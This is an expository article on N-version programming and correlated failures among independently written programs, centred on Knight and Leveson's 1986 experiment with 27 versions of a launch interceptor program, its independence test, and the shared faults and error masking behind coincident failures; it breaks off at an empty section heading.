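# Correlated failures in N-version programming and the limits of voting among programs

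## What N-version programming is and why it needs independent failures

N-version programming is a way of building software that keeps working when part of it is wrong. Several programmers or teams each write a complete program from the same specification, without consulting one another. All N programs then run on the same inputs, and a component called the voter passes on the output that most of them give. If a mistake in one of three programs makes its output wrong on some input, the other two outvote it and the user never sees the wrong answer.

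In a group of three programs, two that fail on the same input can outvote the correct one, so the method's reliability depends on how rarely this happens. Its proponents expected such shared failures to be rare because the programmers worked separately. Analyses of the method made a stronger assumption, that the programs fail independently in the statistical sense, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another fails on it. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption on 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and rejected it.

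### From voting circuits to voting programs

The idea came from hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, described a computer with three copies of each logic module and a circuit that takes whatever output at least two of the three give. Identical copies are good enough because the faults are physical, and a component that burns out in one module does not damage the other two.

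Software does not burn out. Its faults are mistakes that people made while specifying, designing or writing it, and every copy contains them. "Copying software will also copy the dormant software faults," as Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, put it. Nor does running the program again help. A program that has failed on a particular input will, under exactly the same circumstances, fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Three copies of a faulty program return the same wrong output three times, and the vote is unanimous. (Hardware is open to the same trouble when the fault is in the design. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.)

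Copies of a program don't protect against its design faults, so the remaining option is to have the program written more than once. Algirdas Avizienis began developing this approach at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975 and first called it "redundant programming". He and Liming Chen published the first detailed account of N-version programming in 1977 and a second paper in 1978, with results from sets of 27 and 16 programs.

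The idea is much older. Avizienis traces it to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers" (who were then people), preferably by different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that a complicated formula could be arranged in two totally distinct ways, with a set of punched cards for each. If the results agreed, he thought, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all."

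By 1990 N-version programming had many procedural rules. In Avizienis's account, the specification should state what the program must do but not how, since any hint about how pushes the teams toward the same solution. The teams may not talk to each other. They send written questions to a coordinating team, which answers in writing and keeps a record. If two programs later turn out to contain related faults, someone can check the record for shared information that may have caused them. The voter compares outputs at agreed points in the computation and tolerates small numerical differences.

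The teams usually all work from a single specification. Avizienis calls it the "hard core" of the approach and warns that an ambiguity or omission in it can lead otherwise independent teams into related faults. He and others tried giving teams different specifications, but these were still derived from the same requirements.

### Faults, failures and a small example

A toy problem is enough to define a few terms needed for the arithmetic. Suppose four programmers each write a program to the same specification: given a year, output whether it is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not.

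| Version | Rule in the program | Output for 1900 | Output for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divisible by 4 | leap (wrong) | leap |
| B | Divisible by 4 and not by 100 | not leap | not leap (wrong) |
| C | The full rule | not leap | leap |
| D | Last two digits divisible by 4 | leap (wrong) | leap |

Each of the four programs is a *version*. A *fault* is a mistake in a program's text, such as the missing exception for centuries in A. A *failure* is a wrong or missing output on a particular input, such as A's output for 1900. A program with a fault can still give the right output, as A does for 2000 and for every year that is not a century. A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, as A and D do on 1900. A and D also have a *shared fault*, because both programmers forgot about centuries, although they wrote their tests differently.

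Marking an output "wrong" in the table requires an *oracle*, which is any source used to determine the correct output for an input. A printed calendar is enough for leap years. A flight controller has no comparable list of correct outputs, so testers may have to use a reference program whose output they take as correct.

A majority vote among A, B and C is right for every year, even though A and B are both faulty, because they fail on different years. If D replaces B, the majority is wrong on every year that A gets wrong, including 1900, so voting is no better than running A alone.

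Each version's behavior on a given year is fixed in advance, so the probabilities here describe uncertainty about which input will come next, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. The probabilities with which inputs arise form the *usage distribution*, and a failure rate is defined only for a given usage distribution. Version A never fails on years between 1901 and 2099, but for a year drawn at random from 1601 to 2000, it fails on 3 of the 400 possible years (1700, 1800 and 1900).

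Two versions *fail independently* if the probability that both fail on a random input equals the product of their separate failure rates (Bishop, 1995, *Review of Software Design Diversity*). For a year drawn at random from 1601 to 2000, A and D each fail with probability 3/400. If they failed independently, both would fail on about one draw in 18,000, but they actually both fail on one in 133. A and B never fail together, though with independent failures they would do so about once in 53,000 draws. Having different people write the versions does not by itself guarantee any of these outcomes.

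When the output is yes or no, two versions that both return a wrong answer must return the same one. When there are more possible outputs, such as the number of days between two dates, two failing versions might well return different wrong answers, and a voter comparing three versions would then find no majority. Researchers disagreed about whether this counts as a failure of the whole system. Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it does, citing the standard engineering definition of failure as the inability to perform a required function. The calculation below also counts such cases as system failures.

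### The arithmetic of a majority of three

Suppose three versions each fail on a random input with probability p, independently of one another. The system fails when at least two of them do.

Take first the case of exactly two failures. The chance that versions 1 and 2 fail while version 3 succeeds is p × p × (1 − p). Three different pairs could be the failing one, so this case contributes 3p²(1 − p). The chance that all three fail is p³. The two cases exclude each other, and the total is

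3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 0.001, the first term is 0.000002997 and the second is 0.000000001. The system fails on about 3 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single version. Voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than 300 without anyone having to find a fault.

The gain depends heavily on p. For small p the formula is close to 3p², so the system fails less often than one version by a factor of roughly 1/(3p). If each version fails on one input in ten, the system fails on 2.8 percent of inputs, an improvement of less than four times. At p = 0.5 voting changes nothing, and above that the system fails more often than a single version. More versions help further when p is small. With five, the system fails only if three or more do, which for p = 0.001 happens about once in 100 million inputs. Knight and Leveson describe the failure probability of an N-version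 system as roughly proportional to the Nth power of p, which is right for a system that fails only when every version fails. Under majority voting the exponent is smaller, 2 for three versions and 3 for five, but extra versions still reduce failures greatly when p is small.

The whole improvement comes from multiplying p by p, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Suppose each version still fails on one input in 1,000, but 1 percent of those failures occur on inputs where all three versions fail. These shared failures alone bring the system's failure rate to 10 in a million, over three times the total that the formula gives. If all the failures are shared, as with A and D in the leap-year example, the factor of 300 disappears. Testing the versions one at a time would not reveal that they share failures, because each version's own failure rate is unchanged.

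### What the proponents conjectured

In 1977, Avizienis and Chen based N-version programming on a "fundamental conjecture" that having the programmers work separately would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. They did not claim to have proved that separate work gives independent failures. By 1985, Avizienis had moved the emphasis from faults to their effects. He wrote that independent efforts "will assure a low probability" that leftover design faults cause similar errors at the same comparison point and so lead the voter to a wrong decision. He added that the approach's effectiveness depends on whether this conjecture is valid.

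Neither wording gives a number. Knight and Leveson objected that "low probability" cannot be tested until somebody says how low. They chose to test statistical independence because it is well defined and some practitioners assumed it. Another passage from 1985 also supports this choice. In it, Avizienis explained the hypothesis as meaning that errors in the versions' results "are uncorrelated".

One can consistently reject independence and still accept the weaker conjecture that programs from separate teams will share fewer mistakes than three copies of one team's program. The weaker conjecture is a reason to expect some benefit from voting, but it does not justify the figure of 3 in a million or any other figure.

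### Pairs of programs in service

Engineers began using N-version programming before the question was settled, and one of the first systems in regular use controlled trains. An interlocking is the part of a railway signaling system that keeps a signal at stop until the track ahead is clear and the points are locked in position. *Computer Controlled Interlocking System* (Andersson and Hagelin, 1981) describes one that LM Ericsson built with the Swedish State Railways. Trial operation began in part of the Gothenburg yards in May 1978. Two teams each wrote a program to work out the commands for signals and points, and both programs processed the state of the yard about once a second. The computer then sent out the command from one program with the check bits from the other, so that equipment outside the computer could detect a mismatch. If the two programs gave different results, the signals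 went to red.

The two programs used the same mathematical description of the safety conditions. Signal and traffic experts had examined it in detail, and the developers had tried it out in a simulator, but any error they missed would have reached both programs.

Airbus used a similar approach in its aircraft. On the A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed, and a lasting difference between their outputs disconnected the system. The A320, which entered service in 1988, extended electrical control to all the flight surfaces. According to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006), each of the A320's flight control computers has a command channel and a monitoring channel with different software. If the two channels diverge significantly, the computer cuts itself off and another,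 already running on standby, takes over. The aircraft also carries two types of computer with different functional specifications, and the second type is deliberately simpler.

The railway and the aircraft both compare two programs and switch to something safe when the outputs differ, instead of taking a majority vote. This suits any system that has a safe state or a spare. If failures are independent, the pair is even safer than a majority of three. With p = 0.001, both programs fail together on p × p, or one in a million, inputs, which is a third of the figure for a majority of three. However, the pair also causes a stoppage on about 2 inputs in 1,000, because the system stops whenever one program fails alone.

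### Agreement as a test of correctness

Another early use for multiple versions was testing. Working out the correct output for thousands of test inputs is slow and expensive, so several authors proposed writing two versions, running both on many inputs and treating any disagreement as a sign of a fault. This is now called back-to-back testing. Knight and Leveson report the reasoning that two programs are unlikely to contain identical faults, so their output can be treated as correct as long as they agree. Babbage made the same inference from his two sets of cards. However, if both versions produce the same wrong output for an input, the test misses the failure. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) therefore presents a reliability model that distinguishes correctness from agreement.

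For decades the cost of programmers limited how many versions a project could use, since each one meant paying another person or team. Language models have largely removed that limit, because a model can write dozens of versions of a small program in minutes. A developer who has no oracle can run them all and treat the most common output as correct. How much the developer can trust that output depends on how often programs from one model, or from several, fail on the same inputs.

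## The Knight and Leveson experiment of 1986

By the early 1980s, several groups had found the same mistakes in programs written by different people. Knight and Leveson mention 21 related faults that Avizienis and John Kelly found in one set of programs, and a 1981 report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe. But versions that fail independently will still sometimes fail together, and none of the earlier experiments could show whether joint failures happened more often than expected by chance. In two of them, the only check on the output was whether the two versions agreed.

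To test for independence, Knight and Leveson needed many versions, a very large number of inputs, and an oracle that did not rely on agreement among the versions. They collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs.

### The launch interceptor problem

The program is part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. It takes 2 to 100 planar points, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to unlock the button that launches an interceptor.

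Researchers had used the problem several times before. Dunham and Lauterbach (1988), in *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, trace it to a 1973 study at the aerospace company TRW. Boeing began using it in 1979 to measure how often individual faults make a program fail, and Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, reported that the rates varied widely from one fault to another. The Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina then had three programmers each write a version. The institute's specification turned out to have ambiguities, which Knight and Leveson removed when they rewrote it for their experiment.

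The program first works out which of 15 *launch interceptor conditions* are true. All of them are geometric:

- Condition 1 is true if some two consecutive points are more than a given length apart.
- Condition 2 is true if some three consecutive points do not all fit inside or on a circle of a given radius.
- Condition 3 is true if some three consecutive points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount.
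- Conditions 4 to 7 concern the area of a triangle, the quadrants that the points lie in, whether the x coordinate ever decreases, and how far points lie from a line.
- Conditions 8 to 12 repeat five of these tests on points that have a given number of other points between them.
- Conditions 13 to 15 each add a second requirement to one of the repeated tests.

The lengths, radii and other limits are inputs too, so they change from one run to the next.

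The program then combines the conditions in pairs. An input table specifies whether to join each pair with AND, join it with OR, or ignore it, in which case the result counts as true. Suppose condition 1 is false and conditions 2 and 3 are true. If the table joins conditions 1 and 2 with AND, and conditions 1 and 3 with OR, the first result is false and the second is true. Another input marks which conditions matter for this launch, and every pair that includes one of them must be true. If condition 1 matters, the false result for conditions 1 and 2 keeps the button locked.

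The logic and most of the geometry are simple, but there are many special cases, such as when three points lie on a line or two points coincide. The specification covers some special cases explicitly, for example by placing a point at the origin in the first quadrant.

For each input, a version produced 241 Boolean results: a 15 × 15 array, a list of 15 more, and the launch decision. An interceptor system would act only on the launch decision, but Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 results differed from the oracle's, or if the version caused an exception, for example by trying to take the square root of a negative number. A version could therefore fail on an input and still make the right launch decision, and two versions could fail on the same input by getting different results wrong.

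### Writing the versions

The programmers were students in graduate and senior-level computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, fourteen were working toward a bachelor's degree, eight toward a master's and four toward a doctorate. Most had worked as programmers for only a few months, though experience ranged from none to more than ten years. On average, they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging and testing it.

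The students all wrote in Pascal, but each university used a different compiler and type of computer. Knight and Leveson explained the purpose of the experiment and told the students not to discuss the project with one another. In *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a progress report to NASA, Knight (1986) described "extensive efforts" to prevent cooperation and exchanges of information about the designs. Students emailed questions about the specification, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer.

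The students could choose their own methods and consult any reference book, so two of them might have taken a formula from the same page. Knight and Leveson accepted this because two companies working separately could do the same.

Each programmer received 15 sets of input data with the expected outputs, to use in debugging. They also received a function for comparing real numbers to six significant digits, and the specification required them to use it for every such comparison. The Research Triangle Institute had found that programs computing the same quantity in different orders could get slightly different numbers and so appear to disagree. The function was meant to prevent this.

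### The acceptance test

Once a student considered the program finished, it had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a new set for each version.

Using a separate test set for each version made it less likely that testing would remove coincident failures before the experiment began. Suppose four students make the same geometric mistake, and their versions fail on the same rare inputs. If all versions had to pass one common set that happened to contain such an input, the test would expose the mistake in all four, and the students would correct it. With separate sets, a case that exposes the mistake in one version will usually be absent from the sets for the other three.

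The test was also short on purpose. Knight and Leveson later explained that they wanted to check that the versions were suitable while the students were still available, without removing too many of the faults they hoped to study. Very few versions failed it. A version that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of passing 200 random cases, and even the worst of the 27 had about one chance in seven of passing. The versions that entered the experiment could therefore still contain the kind of faults that ordinary testing misses.

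### A million inputs and the gold program

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers at the University of Virginia and NASA's Langley Research Center ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs. Knight and Leveson generated the inputs at random from a usage distribution that people at Boeing considered realistic.

Knight and Leveson regarded each input as an unusual event. A real radar's picture would stay almost the same from one scan to the next unless something entered its field of view. If an unusual event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of service.

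Knight and Leveson could not check a million outputs by hand, so they used a twenty-eighth program, which they call the gold program, as the oracle. It was originally a FORTRAN program from the Research Triangle Institute, and they had it rewritten in Pascal and reviewed line by line. The institute had already run it on several million inputs. According to Dunham and Lauterbach, the institute compared its three programmers' versions with each other and with an extensively tested comparison program, and stopped to investigate every difference. This procedure would have missed an error that all four programs shared.

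Mistakes in the gold program are unlikely to explain the coincident failures. Such a mistake would have made every student version that was right on that input appear to fail. On each of the million inputs, at most eight of the 27 versions disagreed with the gold program, and the rest matched all 241 of its results. Any mistake in it would therefore have required at least 19 versions to give the same wrong results. Knight and Leveson thought it very unlikely that all 28 programs shared a fault. They added that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion, because it would mean more coincident failures than they had counted.

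### How often the versions failed

Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and another eight failed fewer than 100 times in the million runs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. Twenty-one of the students estimated the reliability of their own programs, and their median estimate was 95 percent, but every version was right more than 99 percent of the time.

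The worst was version 22, which failed on 9,656 inputs. That is more than half of the 18,962 failures that the 27 versions had between them. The mean was 702 failures per version, a rate of about 0.0007. (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, put the number of versions with at least one failure at 24. The original failure counts give 21.)

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Whether that is a lot depends on the number expected if the versions had failed independently, which can be calculated from their separate failure rates.

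### The test of independence

Let p₁ be the failure rate of version 1, p₂ that of version 2, and so on up to p₂₇. Each is the number of failures divided by a million, so p₂₂ is 0.009656. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a random input is the product of their separate chances of success:

P0 = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

With the published failure counts, P0 comes to 0.981165.

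Next comes the probability that exactly one version fails. For version 1 to be the only failure, it must fail while the other 26 succeed. P0 already contains the factor (1 − p₁) for version 1's success, so dividing by that factor and multiplying by p₁ gives the probability wanted. The same step works for each of the other versions, and adding up all 27 cases gives

P1 = P0·p₁/(1 − p₁) + P0·p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P0·p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇),

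which is 0.018708. The only remaining possibility is that two or more versions fail:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1 ≈ 0.000127.

In a million inputs, independent versions would therefore fail together on about 127. The observed number was 1,255, almost ten times as many. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, also gives 127 as the expected number.

The count will vary around 127 by chance from one campaign to the next. If each of the n inputs has probability Pmore of making two or more versions fail, and the inputs are drawn independently, the number of inputs that do so, K, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a million tosses of a heavily biased coin. Its mean is n·Pmore and its standard deviation is √(n·Pmore·(1 − Pmore)). The standard deviation here is about 11.3, so counts between roughly 105 and 149 would be unremarkable.

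With n this large, the binomial distribution is close to a normal one, and Knight and Leveson measured the excess in standard deviations:

z = (K − n·Pmore) / √(n·Pmore·(1 − Pmore)).

They obtained z = 100.51 (the rounded failure rates above give 100.2). If failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only about one time in a hundred, so they used 2.33 as the threshold for rejecting independence with 99 percent confidence. Ron and colleagues use 2.576, the corresponding threshold for a test that also counts surprisingly low values as evidence against independence. The Shape of Code post points out that the normal approximation is unreliable when probabilities are this close to zero, and that exact methods are now easy to use. The gap between 127 and 1,255 is far too large for this inaccuracy to change the result.

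The model also assumes that a version is equally likely to fail on every test case. Knight and Leveson justified this by arguing that every input was random and that, before testing, they knew nothing about where the faults were. They concluded that only the model's independence assumption could be wrong.

### How many versions failed at once

K counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or eight. The test therefore ignores some of the strongest evidence against independence, which appears when the inputs are grouped by the number of versions that failed. Knight and Leveson published the observed counts for two or more versions, and the rest of the table is calculated from those counts and the failure rates.

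| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| 1 | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 73 | under 0.00001 |
| 6 | 32 | under 0.00001 |
| 7 | 12 | under 0.00001 |
| 8 | 2 | under 0.00001 |

Two versions failed on the same input about four times as often as independence predicts. The prediction was much further off for larger groups. If failures were independent, exactly four versions would fail together about once in a thousand campaigns of this size, but they did so on 242 inputs in this one. There were also about 2,400 more inputs than expected on which no version failed, because the failures were concentrated on fewer inputs.

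The tenfold excess is an average over versions with very different failure rates. Version 22 failed so often that pairs including it account for about 90 of the 127 coincidences expected by chance. Pairs among the other 26 versions account for only about 38.

### Failures shared across the two universities

Students at the same university take the same courses from the same teachers, which could explain coincident failures within one group. Knight and Leveson therefore published the number of coincident failures for every pair of one Virginia version and one Irvine version. In 36 of the 90 such pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the two versions failed together on at least one input.

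Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 on which version 8 failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions each failed on all 71.

| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Failed together | Expected with independent failures |
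|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 323 | 0.3 |
| 7 (71) | 12 (427) | 71 | 0.03 |
| 7 (71) | 14 (1,368) | 71 | 0.1 |
| 3 (2,297) | 25 (97) | 94 | 0.2 |
| 3 (2,297) | 22 (9,656) | 52 | 22 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 15 | 11 |

The last pair is close to independent. Version 24, from Irvine, failed 260 times, and none of those failures coincided with a failure of a Virginia version. Rejecting independence for the whole set of 27 does not rule out individual pairs that share few failures or none, so it would matter a great deal which three versions happened to be chosen for a voting system.

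Knight and Leveson wrote that they had found "the exact opposite" of the suspected clustering of failures within one university, but their data support a weaker claim. There were 4,550 cases in which a pair of versions failed on the same input, counting an input with three failing versions as three pairs. In 1,773 of these the two versions came from different universities, and in 2,777 they came from the same one. If failures were independent, the expected numbers would be about 59 and 69. Pairs from different universities therefore failed together 30 times as often as expected, and pairs from the same university 40 times as often. Coming from different universities may have helped a little, but the great majority of the correlation remained between programs written by students who lived 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other.

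The two groups did share the problem and its specification. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since it had been used in an earlier experiment, and they saw misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic in the faults they had examined.

### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson formally concluded that the assumption of independence does not hold "for the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". They left open whether the result extends to other programs and asked for more experiments. Because the versions were small, between 327 and 1,004 lines, they thought the result applied only to duplicating small pieces of a large system. They still considered this case realistic, because few projects could afford to write an entire system two or three times and most would duplicate only the critical parts.

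Knight and Leveson also denied having shown that N-version programming does not work. Knight told NASA that the experiment included no attempt to measure how much voting improves reliability. The results imply that an N-version system may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. They wrote that a system might still reach the reliability it needs with more versions, if its designers calculated the number from a model that allows for coincident failures. In the abstract, which they had already published with a technical report in 1985, Knight and Leveson advised that N-version programming "must be used with care".

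Knight and Leveson narrowed their recommendation for systems on which lives depend after the preprint. There, they suggested that the use of N-version programming in such systems "should be deferred until further evidence is available". In the journal text, as they quote it in their later reply, they recommended deferral only for systems whose reliability analysis assumed independent failures. They also narrowed the main conclusion, changing the claim that independence is fundamental to "the analysis" of N-version programming to say "some analyses".

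Knight and Leveson were more doubtful about relying on chance to make versions different. Hardware designers look for ways that redundant parts could fail together, then change the designs to prevent such failures or make them less likely. Knight and Leveson thought software might need equivalent techniques, which they did not expect to be simple.

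## How separate programmers came to fail on the same inputs

The test of independence used only counts of failures. To learn why the versions failed together, Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the program text. They counted a mistake repeated in two similar launch conditions as two faults. For each fault, they wrote a correction that could be switched on or off separately.

Six versions had no known faults, version 26 had seven, and no other version had more than four. The number of faults was a poor guide to reliability. Version 26 failed 883 times with its seven faults, while version 22 failed 9,656 times with only three.

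In a preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson described two of these shared faults in detail.

### Comparing cosines instead of angles

Several launch conditions compare an angle with a limit. The usual way to calculate an angle from three points gives its cosine first, and four programmers compared the cosines instead of calculating the angles. This works in exact arithmetic because the cosine always decreases as the angle increases from 0 to 180 degrees. But all the programmers had to make every comparison with the supplied function, which uses only six significant digits.

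Near 180 degrees, or π radians, the cosine hardly changes as the angle does. Suppose the limit is 3.14109 radians and the angle is 3.14079, clearly below it. Their cosines are −0.99999987 and −0.99999968, which both round to −1.00000 at six digits, so a program that compares cosines treats the angle as equal to the limit and gets the condition wrong. Near a right angle, two angles that agree to six digits can have cosines that differ at six digits.

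The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. The programs may have calculated their cosines differently and so failed on different borderline cases. Eight is still far more than chance would produce. Even if all four versions had failed 206 times, we would expect only about 0.25 such inputs in the million if the failures were independent.

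Versions can therefore share a fault but rarely fail together because of it. Four people made this mistake, yet it accounts for at most eight of the 1,255 inputs on which two or more versions failed. It was also partly a product of the experiment, since the six-digit function meant to prevent spurious disagreements made this one more common. It might not have mattered much in service. Bishop points out that a borderline discrepancy in a real interceptor would only delay the launch by a few cycles, because new radar data keep arriving.

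### Three points in a straight line

The other shared fault was that more than one programmer forgot a case when testing whether three points lie on a line. A program can test this by taking one of the points as the vertex and measuring the angle between the lines to the other two. If the points are on a line, the angle is 0 degrees when the vertex is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle, which is the case they forgot.

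A program might need this test for Condition 2, which depends on whether three points fit in a circle of a given radius. A common formula for the circle through three points divides by the area of the triangle they form. If the points lie on a line, the area is zero and the formula fails, so the program has to recognize this case and measure the distance between the outer points instead.

Knight and Leveson report that the fault made one of the affected versions fail 231 times and another 37 times, and that the first failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared inputs would have been less than 0.01. The counts differ because the effect of the mistake depended on the rest of each program, and the first program's algorithm exposed it more often.

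### A wrong array index

Other faults were ordinary slips. One programmer passed the coordinates of three points to a function but typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, so the second point got the first point's y coordinate. This caused 1,297 failures, more than either shared fault caused in any version for which Knight and Leveson give a figure. Another programmer's function never set its result on one path, so it returned whatever was already in the memory location for its result. That value was sometimes acceptable, but the version still failed 607 times.

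Knight and Leveson classed both slips as unique to individual versions, although they also wrote that wrong array indexes "occurred in several versions". Typing the wrong letter is a common mistake, but two programmers are unlikely to type the same wrong letter in equivalent places.

Counts of shared faults depend on where one draws this line. In his 1995 review, Bishop lists eight similar faults in the 27 versions, the most widespread in four. In *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs* (2015), he says the most widespread fault was in possibly seven versions. He also made a rough count there by looking for faults with the same or similar failure rates, and concluded that 35 of the 45 occurred in only one version. That leaves 10 shared faults, or 22 percent, instead of about half.

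However, matching failure rates probably misses shared faults. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, so this method would count it as two unrelated faults. The figure of one half is also uncertain, because Knight and Leveson called their analysis preliminary and did not publish the list behind it in 1986.

### Different faults that fail on the same inputs

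Shared mistakes explain only some of the coincident failures. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) divided the causes into two classes: equivalent logical errors made by different programmers, and apparently different errors that still made versions fail on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

Many of these faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. "This puzzled us," Knight and Leveson wrote in their later reply, until they realized that the versions were alike in the function each computed along the path it took for a particular input, not in the faulty statements themselves. For example, if an input contains three points on a line, one program might divide by zero when it works out a circle, and another might misjudge an angle. The same unusual arrangement of points triggers both mistakes, even though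 they look unrelated.

The index slip appears to be an example. Knight and Leveson do not identify the version that contained it, but the failure counts suggest it was version 14, which had two faults and 1,368 failures. Of those failures, 71 were on inputs where versions 7 and 12 also failed, which leaves exactly 1,297. Version 8 shared 26 failures with version 14 but only one with version 12, so at least 25 of the 26 were among the 1,297. If the versions failed independently, the expected number would be 0.4. A typing error that Knight and Leveson considered unique thus seems to have caused failures on many of the same inputs as version 8's faults.

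The published table of coincident failures contains further evidence that certain inputs were troublesome for many programs. Versions 3 and 8, both from Virginia, had nearly the same number of failures in common with each of these six versions from Irvine:

| Irvine version | Failures shared with version 3 | Failures shared with version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 58 | 58 |
| 14 | 28 | 26 |
| 20 | 325 | 323 |
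| 23 | 72 | 71 |
| 25 | 94 | 94 |
| 26 | 115 | 110 |

The simplest explanation is that most of these are the same inputs. The table cannot show whether the eight programs contained the same mistake, several different mistakes, or a mix of the two.

Each fault makes a program fail on some region of the space of possible inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports maps of such regions that Knight made with Paul Ammann. They took an input on which one of the 1986 programs failed and varied two of its coordinates in small steps, keeping everything else fixed. The failures formed patches with no correct outputs inside them. The patches differed enormously in size. A step of 0.2 was small enough to map one, but another needed steps of 0.000001. Two versions fail together wherever their failure regions overlap, however different the faults look in the code.

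### Errors that other values hide

Peter Bishop and his colleagues found another way for unrelated faults to produce coincident failures. They were studying programs from the Project on Diverse Software, or PODS, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor when its power rises too high. Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986), in *PODS*, described the original project. In a follow-up, researchers modified early versions of the programs so that they could switch on one fault at a time. For every pair of faults, they compared the actual rate of coincident failure with the rate that independence predicts:

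D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails)).

Independent failures give D = 1. Bishop reports that the observed values ranged from far above 1 to far below it. The very low values came from pairs in which one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0. Such a pair could never fail on the same input, because the correct output would have to be both 0 and 1.

Some groups of pairs had almost the same high D even though the faults, their failure rates and the data they used had little in common. The cause was an OR operation. Suppose an output is true if any one of several conditions is true, and each of two programs has a fault that sometimes turns a false condition true. If another condition is true, the mistake has no effect because the output is true anyway. Each fault can therefore affect the output only when every condition should be false.

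Let P₀ be the probability of that happening. When it does, let the fault in program A act with probability a and the fault in program B with probability b, independently of each other. Then

- A fails with probability P₀a, and B with probability P₀b.
- Both fail with probability P₀ab.
- Independence predicts P₀a × P₀b = P₀²ab.

Dividing the second line by the third gives D = 1/P₀. If every condition should be false on one input in 100, the programs fail together 100 times as often as predicted, whatever a and b are. Bishop calls this *error masking*.

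The launch interceptor problem has many opportunities for masking errors. Nearly every condition is true if "at least one set" of points meets some test, so it is an OR over as many as 99 pairs or 98 triples of consecutive points. A program can misjudge one triple and still get the condition right because of another. This may be why the index slip caused so few failures, which surprised Knight and Leveson.

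Bishop's analysis suggests that masking could raise coincident failures in this problem by a factor of 10 to 100, and he thinks the problem may be close to a worst case. That range covers the average excess in the 1986 data, which was 30 to 40 times, but not the strongest pairs. Versions 8 and 20 failed together about 1,000 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and versions 7 and 12 about 2,300 times. Masking also can't be the only source of dependence in general, because later experiments still found coincident failures in arithmetic problems that left little room for it.

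### Was the specification to blame?

The PODS teams were experienced and had good quality control. When they ran their finished programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Two of these faults occurred in two versions each. The other five occurred in only one version each, because the teams had interpreted the same unclear passages differently. So an unclear specification doesn't always mislead everyone in the same way. No input made more than eight of the 27 versions from 1986 fail, but that doesn't rule out their specification as a cause.

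People still blame the 1986 specification. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) quotes a correspondent who argues that the common faults involved boundary cases the specification left out. Jones answered that the trouble was in both the specification and the code.

Knight and Leveson printed the whole specification, so readers can check it. One of its rules for special cases leaves an angle undefined if an outer point coincides with the vertex, and condition 7 has a separate rule for when the first and last points are the same. The conditions about circles have no rule for three points on a line, but they have only one correct answer for such points. The cosine mistake is similar, because the specification gives the limits as angles and requires a six-digit comparison.

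In both cases the specification defined the correct answer but did not warn programmers that computing it needed care. A warning might have helped, but the rules of N-version programming discourage hints about method. Knight and Leveson were therefore right that the specification was not to blame for these two faults. They thought the same of the other shared faults, but did not describe those in the 1986 paper.

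### Hard parts and common misconceptions

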